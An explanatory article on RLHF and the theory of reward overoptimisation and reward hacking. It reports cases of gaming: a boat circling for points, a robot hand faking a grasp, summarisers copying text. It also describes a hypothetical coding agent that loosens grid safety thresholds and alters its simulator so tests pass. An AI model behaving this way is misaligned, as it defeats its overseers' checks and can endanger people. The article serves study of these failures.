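# Human Preference Feedback as a Training Target: What RLHF Fixes and What It Leaves Open

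## How human preferences become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts itself to receive more. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward. RLHF replaces that rule with a learned one. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions become the reward. Researchers first made the method work at scale on simulated robots and video games. It is now best known for its use in language models, where it helped turn programs that only continue a text into assistants that carry out requests.

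The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible response. What developers and users want from it is the *intended objective*, which nobody observes directly. Training instead raises a score called the *proxy reward*. RLHF is used in the hope that a proxy learned from people will track the intended objective better than one a programmer writes down. Most of the research on RLHF's weaknesses concerns how well it does so once training optimizes the proxy heavily.

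### The boat that did not finish

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known failure of a hand-written reward in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets beside the route but none for progress along it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

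The learning algorithm had worked correctly, and the fault lay in the score. DeepMind (2020) later used the case to explain reward shaping, which means giving a program small rewards along the way so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is best, and here they did, because going in circles scored higher than racing. A stronger learner would presumably have found the lagoon sooner. The remedy therefore had to change the score. Clark and Amodei proposed human feedback as one way to do this, and thought a very small amount might have kept the boat from circling.

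### Learning a reward from clips

Six months later, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published a working version of that remedy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Their system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the predicted reward. In the second, the system shows a person pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and the person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the third, a neural network called the *reward model* fits all the comparisons so far and supplies the predicted reward for the next round of updates.

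The person only has to recognise when the task is done well, and never has to perform or define it. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

The method needed surprisingly little labour. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train a policy nearly as well as reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human feedback beat one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's own score, because the raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps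 because short clips of the game are hard to understand. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

In the main demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one of the researchers less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was much less elegant, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). DeepMind (2017) argued that this approach helps with safety because people who don't have to specify a goal in advance can't specify it slightly wrong.

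An experiment in OpenAI's own post qualifies that lesson. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand in front of the camera's view of the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

The boat exploited a score that a programmer had written carelessly. The hand's reward model may well have correctly predicted which clip a person would choose, as it was built to do, but the person was looking from a bad angle. More comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed the mistake. To fix it, somebody had to notice the trick and change what evaluators could see.

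### The language-model version

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) then applied it to summaries. The three-step form that later accounts treat as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that raters much preferred to the original.

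Developers begin with *supervised fine-tuning*. Raters, the people paid to write or judge outputs, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and 40 contractors. The resulting model usually becomes the *reference policy*, the starting point from which developers measure later changes in the model.

Next, raters ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons from a single reading of the prompt. Ranking also has advantages over having people write more example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and that judging two candidates is often far easier than composing an ideal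 one.

To turn choices into scores, the reward model relies on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

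loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over all comparisons. Suppose the model puts A one point ahead of B. A rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the average loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.73, that is, when the gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no predicted choice, so the data determine only the differences between scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged zero. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other, which may not match how much better it is. A minor flaw that every rater notices can produce a wider gap than a serious error that most miss. If everyone chose the same response, the formula would push the gap towards infinity. Christiano and colleagues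 prevented this by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time.

The third step is reinforcement learning proper. The policy answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update, shifts the policy towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

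expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. *KL divergence* measures that movement in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. The coefficient β scales the penalty, so a smaller β lets optimisation push the policy further from the reference.

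Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence. When they removed it and trained on an artificial reward for positive sentiment, the continuations became strings of repeated words.

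### What the objective asks for

This objective has an exact solution, and most of the theory of RLHF starts from it. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy is

π(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words: take the probability each response had at the start, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescale.

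To prove this, we write the KL divergence as an average of logarithms and combine it with the reward. The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution just given. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the policy equals that distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy in this formula as a prior belief about text, the reward as evidence, and training as computing the updated belief.

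In the earlier example, 73 percent of people prefer A to B, and the reward gap is about 1. Suppose the reference policy produces only these two responses, each half the time. The formula multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(1/β). At β = 1, that factor is 2.7 and A's probability rises to 73 percent, which matches the split among the raters. At β = 0.2, the factor is about 148 and A's probability rises to 99.3 percent. The raters' preferences and the reward model are the same in both cases, but the harder optimisation at β = 0.2 leaves the response that 27 percent of people preferred with a probability of only 0.7 percent.

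Developers do work in that region. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles, and at that value one point of reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A finite training run may stop short of the optimum that the formula gives. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the computed optimum on the artificial sentiment reward, they found a significant gap after two million training episodes, though longer training largely closed it.

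### Two other routes to the same place

The simplest alternative to PPO is *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's parameters, although developers sometimes train a model to imitate the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. In the two-response example, best-of-n returns B only if all n draws are B, so the probability of A is 1 − 1/2^n. This is 75 percent with two draws and 99.2 percent with seven.

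| Method | Probability of A | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| Best of 2 | 75.0% | 0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| Best of 7 | 99.2% | 0.65 |

A large n therefore has much the same effect as a small β. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that best-of-n comes close to the KL-regularised solution when responses are long and n grows exponentially with their length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models with memory. Unlike the KL-regularised solution, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the top response's lead doesn't affect which response is chosen.

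Researchers commonly give the distance between best-of-n and the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. For seven draws in the example above, it gives 1.09 nats, while the true distance is 0.65. The formula's value keeps growing with n, but the true distance in that example can never exceed log 2, or 0.69. The error is small when every response is improbable and n is modest, as is usual with long texts. They also proved that the best of n beats a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80 percent for four draws.

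*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run the exact solution backwards. Solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices that contains nothing except the policy and the reference policy:

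P(A beats B) = σ(β log [π(A)/ref(A)] − β log [π(B)/ref(B)])

Training can now fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using the same kind of loss as before. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. A version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

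On the running example, DPO gives the same result as reinforcement learning. Fitting a 73 percent preference at β = 0.2 requires log-odds of 5 in favour of A, which is again a probability of 99.3 percent. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training, which are engineering gains. The subtitle of the original paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model", and this is literally true, because there is still a proxy reward derived from the same comparisons.

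### From what people want to what the model does

All of these methods follow the same sequence. An intended objective shapes a human judgement, the judgement becomes a recorded label, a reward model (explicit or, in DPO, implicit) generalises from the labels, and training moves the policy towards outputs that score well. Each step can fail separately, and the early papers contain examples of failure at nearly every one.

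The rater may not know what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had not written most of the prompts and had to infer what the users meant. They described the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values at large. The training labels also followed different priorities from the final evaluation. The researchers asked raters to put helpfulness first during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation because those were what they really cared about.

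Raters also take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that became what they called "smart copiers". The model trained on news articles copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time, yet raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references in 84 percent of cases. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and raters were told to penalise inaccuracy but were told nothing about copying. That does not explain why they preferred the copies to what people had written. The researchers concluded that some raters were mainly checking for copied text, which is quick to do, and that the labels measured something other than the quality they had in mind.

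**From judgement to label.** A label records which response a rater chose, but not why or how strongly they preferred it. Labels are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four samples, two members of the team agreed about 60 percent of the time, while agreement involving the hired raters was mostly near 40 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. Ouyang and colleagues, who supervised their raters more closely, reported about 73 percent agreement on their own task. This is a rate of agreement between raters, unlike the 73 percent in the worked example. If every pair of responses divided people in the same proportion, 73 percent agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16.

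**From labels to reward model.** The reward model has to extrapolate from thousands of comparisons to every text the policy might produce. The InstructGPT reward model correctly predicted the choices of raters who had supplied its training data 72.4 percent of the time, and those of raters it had never seen 69.6 percent of the time. Both numbers are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, so the model predicted a rater's choices roughly as well as another rater would have. This is reassuring about ordinary responses but gives little evidence about strange ones, because tests like this use responses from the same sort of source as the training data.

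**From reward model to policy.** Training a policy against a reward model can favour outputs that the reward model overrates. If this continues until raising the proxy reward makes true quality worse, it is called overoptimisation. Bugs can also cause harm, as in one run by Ziegler and colleagues, where a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model would probably have produced gibberish if only the reward had flipped, but with both flipped it stayed fluent while being trained towards the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished.

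### A moving policy and a moving target

Both ends of the chain can change over the course of training. *Drift* here refers to two different processes.

The reward model learns from outputs of an earlier policy, and as training proceeds the current policy's outputs become less like them. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of this by gathering all their comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy optimised that part. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar in summarisation, where models trained only on early comparisons often produced inaccurate summaries. Using only early comparisons made no difference in the simpler style tasks, so the effect depends on how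 much the policy has to change and how much the reward model has to learn.

In the other, the *target* moves, either because people's judgements change while the intended objective stays the same, or because what people want changes and the labels no longer reflect it. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked raters for scores from 1 to 10, but found that the scores drifted during training because raters adjusted to the changing policy's outputs. Asking for comparisons removes part of that problem, because a rater who has become stricter overall will still prefer the better of two summaries. It does not help if the rater's idea of "better" has changed.

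As the policy changes during training, researchers usually keep collecting labels on its latest outputs. Ziegler and colleagues did this and retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, but they found it hard to maintain label quality as the labels streamed in. They often noticed a decline only after training had ended, and they planned to collect labels in separate batches in future.

The two processes also call for different tests. If the policy has moved outside the range where the reward model is reliable, fresh human judgements will disagree with the model's scores. If the target has moved, the raters and the reward model may still agree perfectly, so their agreement is no evidence that training is on course. Testing for this requires an outside standard, such as a fact to check or a user's later judgement.

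### Human comparisons in current training

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk given in November, lists three methods for making a base language model useful: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What is RLVR?*, by Kyars, defines the third as training on outcomes that a program can check, in areas such as mathematics and code. Preference tuning has also changed. In the recipe Lambert describes, the model produces new responses over many rounds, a reward model or another language model acting as judge scores them, and DPO, PPO or a relative of best-of-n then updates the policy. A person's choice may therefore affect the policy only indirectly, and some of the preferences come from an AI. According to Lambert (2026), in *From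 Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, reinforcement learning now takes more computing than pretraining does, much of it for agents working in about a million practice environments. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present AI feedback and verifiable rewards as extensions of RLHF, and training for politeness, tone or creativity still needs a source of preferences because no program can check the answer.

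## Theory: how far an imperfect reward can be optimised

A reward model will misjudge some responses, whether people or another AI supplied the labels. Theorists have asked how strongly a developer can optimise a policy against the reward model before the harm from these errors outweighs the benefit of training. The answers depend mostly on how large the rare errors are and how far the policy is allowed to move from the reference policy.

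### Four ways a measure goes wrong

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals true quality plus random error, the highest scores reflect both quality and luck. Suppose raters' mistakes give a reward model random errors whose variance is a third of the variance in quality. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 3 points better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the formula behind this figure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It holds when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. Every inexact measure is subject to this effect. But a higher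 score still means higher expected quality, so this noise makes training less useful than it looks, but not harmful.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the earlier relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the training data. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy will then write answers longer than any rater saw. Gao and colleagues had seen this in the InstructGPT setting, where optimised policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change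 suddenly and sharply.

Length can also illustrate *causal* Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality without causing it. A policy that pads its answers makes them longer but no better, even if the padded answers are of ordinary length. More generally, a little optimisation increases any trait that correlates with high proxy scores, and sycophancy can be one.

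*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In preference training, that agent could be the policy, if it had learned how its grader judges and tailored its answers to the grader. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that their results might not extend to models that could.

Well-behaved regressional noise can't make quality fall as the proxy rises, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall they measured mainly to extremal Goodhart.

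### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer can increase a proxy reward without risking a decrease in the true reward. They call the two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, even if the proxy scores two policies equally when their true rewards differ.

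Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

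The first proxy also fails once the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so one misjudged response is enough to make a proxy hackable. Suppose both rewards run from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best and agree on which responses those are, but a middling response has a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.6. A policy that gives the best response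 half the time and the worst half the time is worth 0.5 on either scale. Switching from that policy to always giving the middling response raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.4.

A language model is a random policy in this sense. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Those sets still contain small continuous variations in every direction, which is the theorem's only requirement for the set. The policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy also form such a set, so a KL limit can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

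For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy exists besides those equivalent to the true reward. This result applies to a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model, for example. To find such a proxy, they gradually change the true reward towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies, and stop when a pair ties. But the theorem shows only that the proxy exists, and the construction starts from the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

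The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any reversal, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. They concluded that developers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy itself before deploying it. Estimating how much damage an imperfect proxy can do requires measuring the size of the loss and how far the policy has moved.

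### How much a KL divergence buys

For rewards with well-behaved tails, there is a simple limit on what a given KL divergence can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. It begins with an inequality that holds for any quantity f computed from a response:

average of f under the policy ≤ KL(policy, ref) + log(average of e^f under ref)

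With f as the reward and β = 1, this is the earlier result that the RLHF objective can never exceed log Z(x), the last term here.

Let R be a reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the reference policy, and let K be the policy's KL divergence from it. Choose f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t. If R has a normal distribution, the last term of the inequality equals t²σ²/2. Call the policy's average improvement in R the gain. Then

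t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, so gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so we may pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The proof uses the normal distribution only to bound the last term by t²σ²/2, so the same limit holds for any reward that satisfies this bound. This includes any reward confined to a fixed interval, with σ equal to half the interval's width.

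The gain is at most 2σ at K = 2 and at most 4σ at K = 8, so quadrupling the divergence only doubles the maximum gain. For a normally distributed reward, about 1 in 44 of the reference policy's own responses is at least 2σ above average, and about 1 in 32,000 is at least 4σ above. Best-of-n comes close to the limit. Choosing the best of 19 responses gives a divergence of 2 nats by the usual formula and gains about 1.8σ. Choosing the best of about 8,100 gives 8 nats and gains about 3.8σ.

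The limit applies to true quality as well as to the proxy, and to losses as well as gains. If quality has equally light tails below its average, substituting −R for R shows that a policy at 2 nats can be at most 2σ worse than the reference policy. A cap on KL divergence therefore limits the damage a bad proxy can do, but it does not determine whether quality rises or falls. Aouad and colleagues derive a separate ceiling on real improvement from the number of comparisons.

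A penalty on KL divergence constrains the policy less tightly than a cap does. If scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, the exact solution at a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 lies 50 nats from the reference policy. At that distance, the limit on gain or loss is 10σ.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of e^(tR) is then infinite for every positive t, and the inequality above gives no limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this is a real failure of the KL penalty, not just of the proof.

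One output is enough to see the problem. Suppose the reference policy produces some string of text with probability one in a billion. The reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1,000, it has no real value, and ordinary responses score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Move 1 percent of the policy's probability to this string, and scale everything else down to 99 percent. The KL divergence is

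0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15 nats

The mean proxy reward rises by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the score were normally distributed with σ = 1, the same 0.15 nats could have raised the mean by at most 0.55. Real quality falls slightly, because 1 percent of answers are now worthless.

The string would be very hard to notice beforehand, since it adds only 0.001 to the variance of the scores. The KL divergence stays small because it grows with the logarithm of how much more probable the string has become. The string is now ten million times more probable, but the logarithm of ten million is about 16, and that figure counts for only 1 percent of responses.

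With a heavy tail, such outputs exist at every scale. If another string has probability one in a trillion and a score of a million, then moving 0.001 percent of the probability to it also adds 10 to the mean, but raises the KL divergence by only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that, in general, when the proxy's scores have a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality has a light tail, such a policy can be better than the reference policy only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

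The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the one-string example, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is more extreme, and puts over half of all probability on the worthless string at any β below about 48. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy produces, and the reference policy would have about a 0.2 percent chance of producing the string in a run of two million episodes. Training would probably have to reach it through similar but less extreme strings that also score too high. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on the training dynamics, and that a policy may well move far from the reference policy and still improve.

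If error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing β towards zero raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between light and heavy tails when they replaced the KL penalty with a rule that accepts only responses above some score. As the threshold rises, independent light-tailed errors (of a slightly stricter kind) let quality rise indefinitely. With heavy-tailed errors, average quality returns to its starting level, because a huge score then most likely comes from a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also ties the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

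Independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example where quality has a normal distribution with σ = 1, and the reward model is exactly right about every response more than 1σ from average. For the rest it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, which average zero at every level of quality. All the tails are light and the proxy is unbiased. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response that is really that good, so quality stops improving as the threshold rises. (They put the limit at 0. It should be 1, because the best of the misjudged responses need the smallest errors, but quality stalls either way.)

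### A guarantee based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume nothing about tails beyond finite variance, and require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending with a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. Small reversals between the proxy and the true reward no longer count, and the definition allows a proxy to be wildly wrong about behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

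One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally. But a policy that optimised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on true improvement, with each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the reference policy:

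true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) also measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over the new policy's behaviour, minus one. The formula comes from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average error by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any proxy gain beyond the most that this error could contribute must come from the true reward.

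Because χ² uses the ratio itself and not its logarithm, it grows enormously when a policy favours something very rare:

| Change to the policy | Proxy gain, in σ | KL divergence (nats) | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, mean shifted by 1σ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Normal scores, mean shifted by 2σ | 2 | 2 | 7.3 |
| Normal scores, mean shifted by 4σ | 4 | 8 | 2,981 |
| 1% of probability on the one-in-a-billion string | 10 | 0.15 | 316 |

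The worthless string has the smallest KL divergence of any change in the table, although it brings the largest proxy gain. Its χ² penalty would be very large.

The table also shows that, with normal scores and a correlation of 0.9, the lower limit on true gain becomes negative once the KL divergence passes about 1.4 nats. Raising the correlation to 0.99 moves this point only to about 2.8 nats. Beyond it, the policy may still be improving, but the theorem no longer guarantees improvement.

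Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model, using a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, each at the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, though a developer could not see the true reward. Either penalty improved on unpenalised training by more than 7 points. The difference between χ² and KL was only 0.13, and the KL runs themselves varied by 0.27.

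Chatbots are a special case in this theory because the policy gives one response and the episode ends. When actions have lasting effects, small changes add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that always gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The theorem therefore compares the situations that two policies reach as well as the actions they take in each. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a similar guarantee in general. Comparing actions alone is equivalent for a single chat response, but not for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. Much of today's reinforcement learning trains such agents.

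### Fixed goals and very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent capable enough to find the best policy for its proxy. They assume that the reward depends only on outcomes and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of two robots. The first runs an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward. It does much worse because it rearranges the world to suit a goal unrelated to what anyone wants.

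To keep such an agent above the threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The outcome used is the one with the highest average. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin flips. One coin's probability of heads equals the safety threshold, and the other's is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The factor 1/p appears because the environment may rule out any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to cover enough of them that at least one will be attainable. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

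For comparison, a ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits, so the roughly 33,000 rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model carried at most about 600,000 bits. The reward model also contained information from pretraining, since it began as a language model trained on human writing, which is full of information about what people value.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer can patch either fault after spotting it, but the theorem concerns the number of faults that nobody has thought of.

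Its boldest assumption is that knowing the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, but reward models work only because similar responses tend to have similar value. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. They argue that the required information can still be huge, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Their figures for the coding agent, terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes, are only illustrative.

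Marklund and colleagues apply the result to any objective that current development methods produce, including RLHF reward models. It has little force when the outcome is only the text of a reply to a given prompt, because the model can produce any text it likes, so p is 1 and the minimum in the example shrinks to 2.3 bits. The theorem matters for agents acting in a world that limits which outcomes are possible. Even there, developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which need not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when these frozen models are safe, and whether continually updating the proxy would avoid the problem.

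They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some proxy optimised at some strength does better than the harmless baseline, however few bits the designer can supply. They limit optimisation with a KL penalty of the same form as in RLHF. The theorem doesn't specify which strength to choose.

### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

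This is good evidence about ordinary responses, but sampling is unlikely to find very rare ones. A set of 16,000 samples has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of including the one-in-a-billion string. The researchers therefore also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. It was so improbable that giving it 1 percent of the policy's probability would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the mean reward by only about 0.02. This is far from catastrophic Goodhart, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

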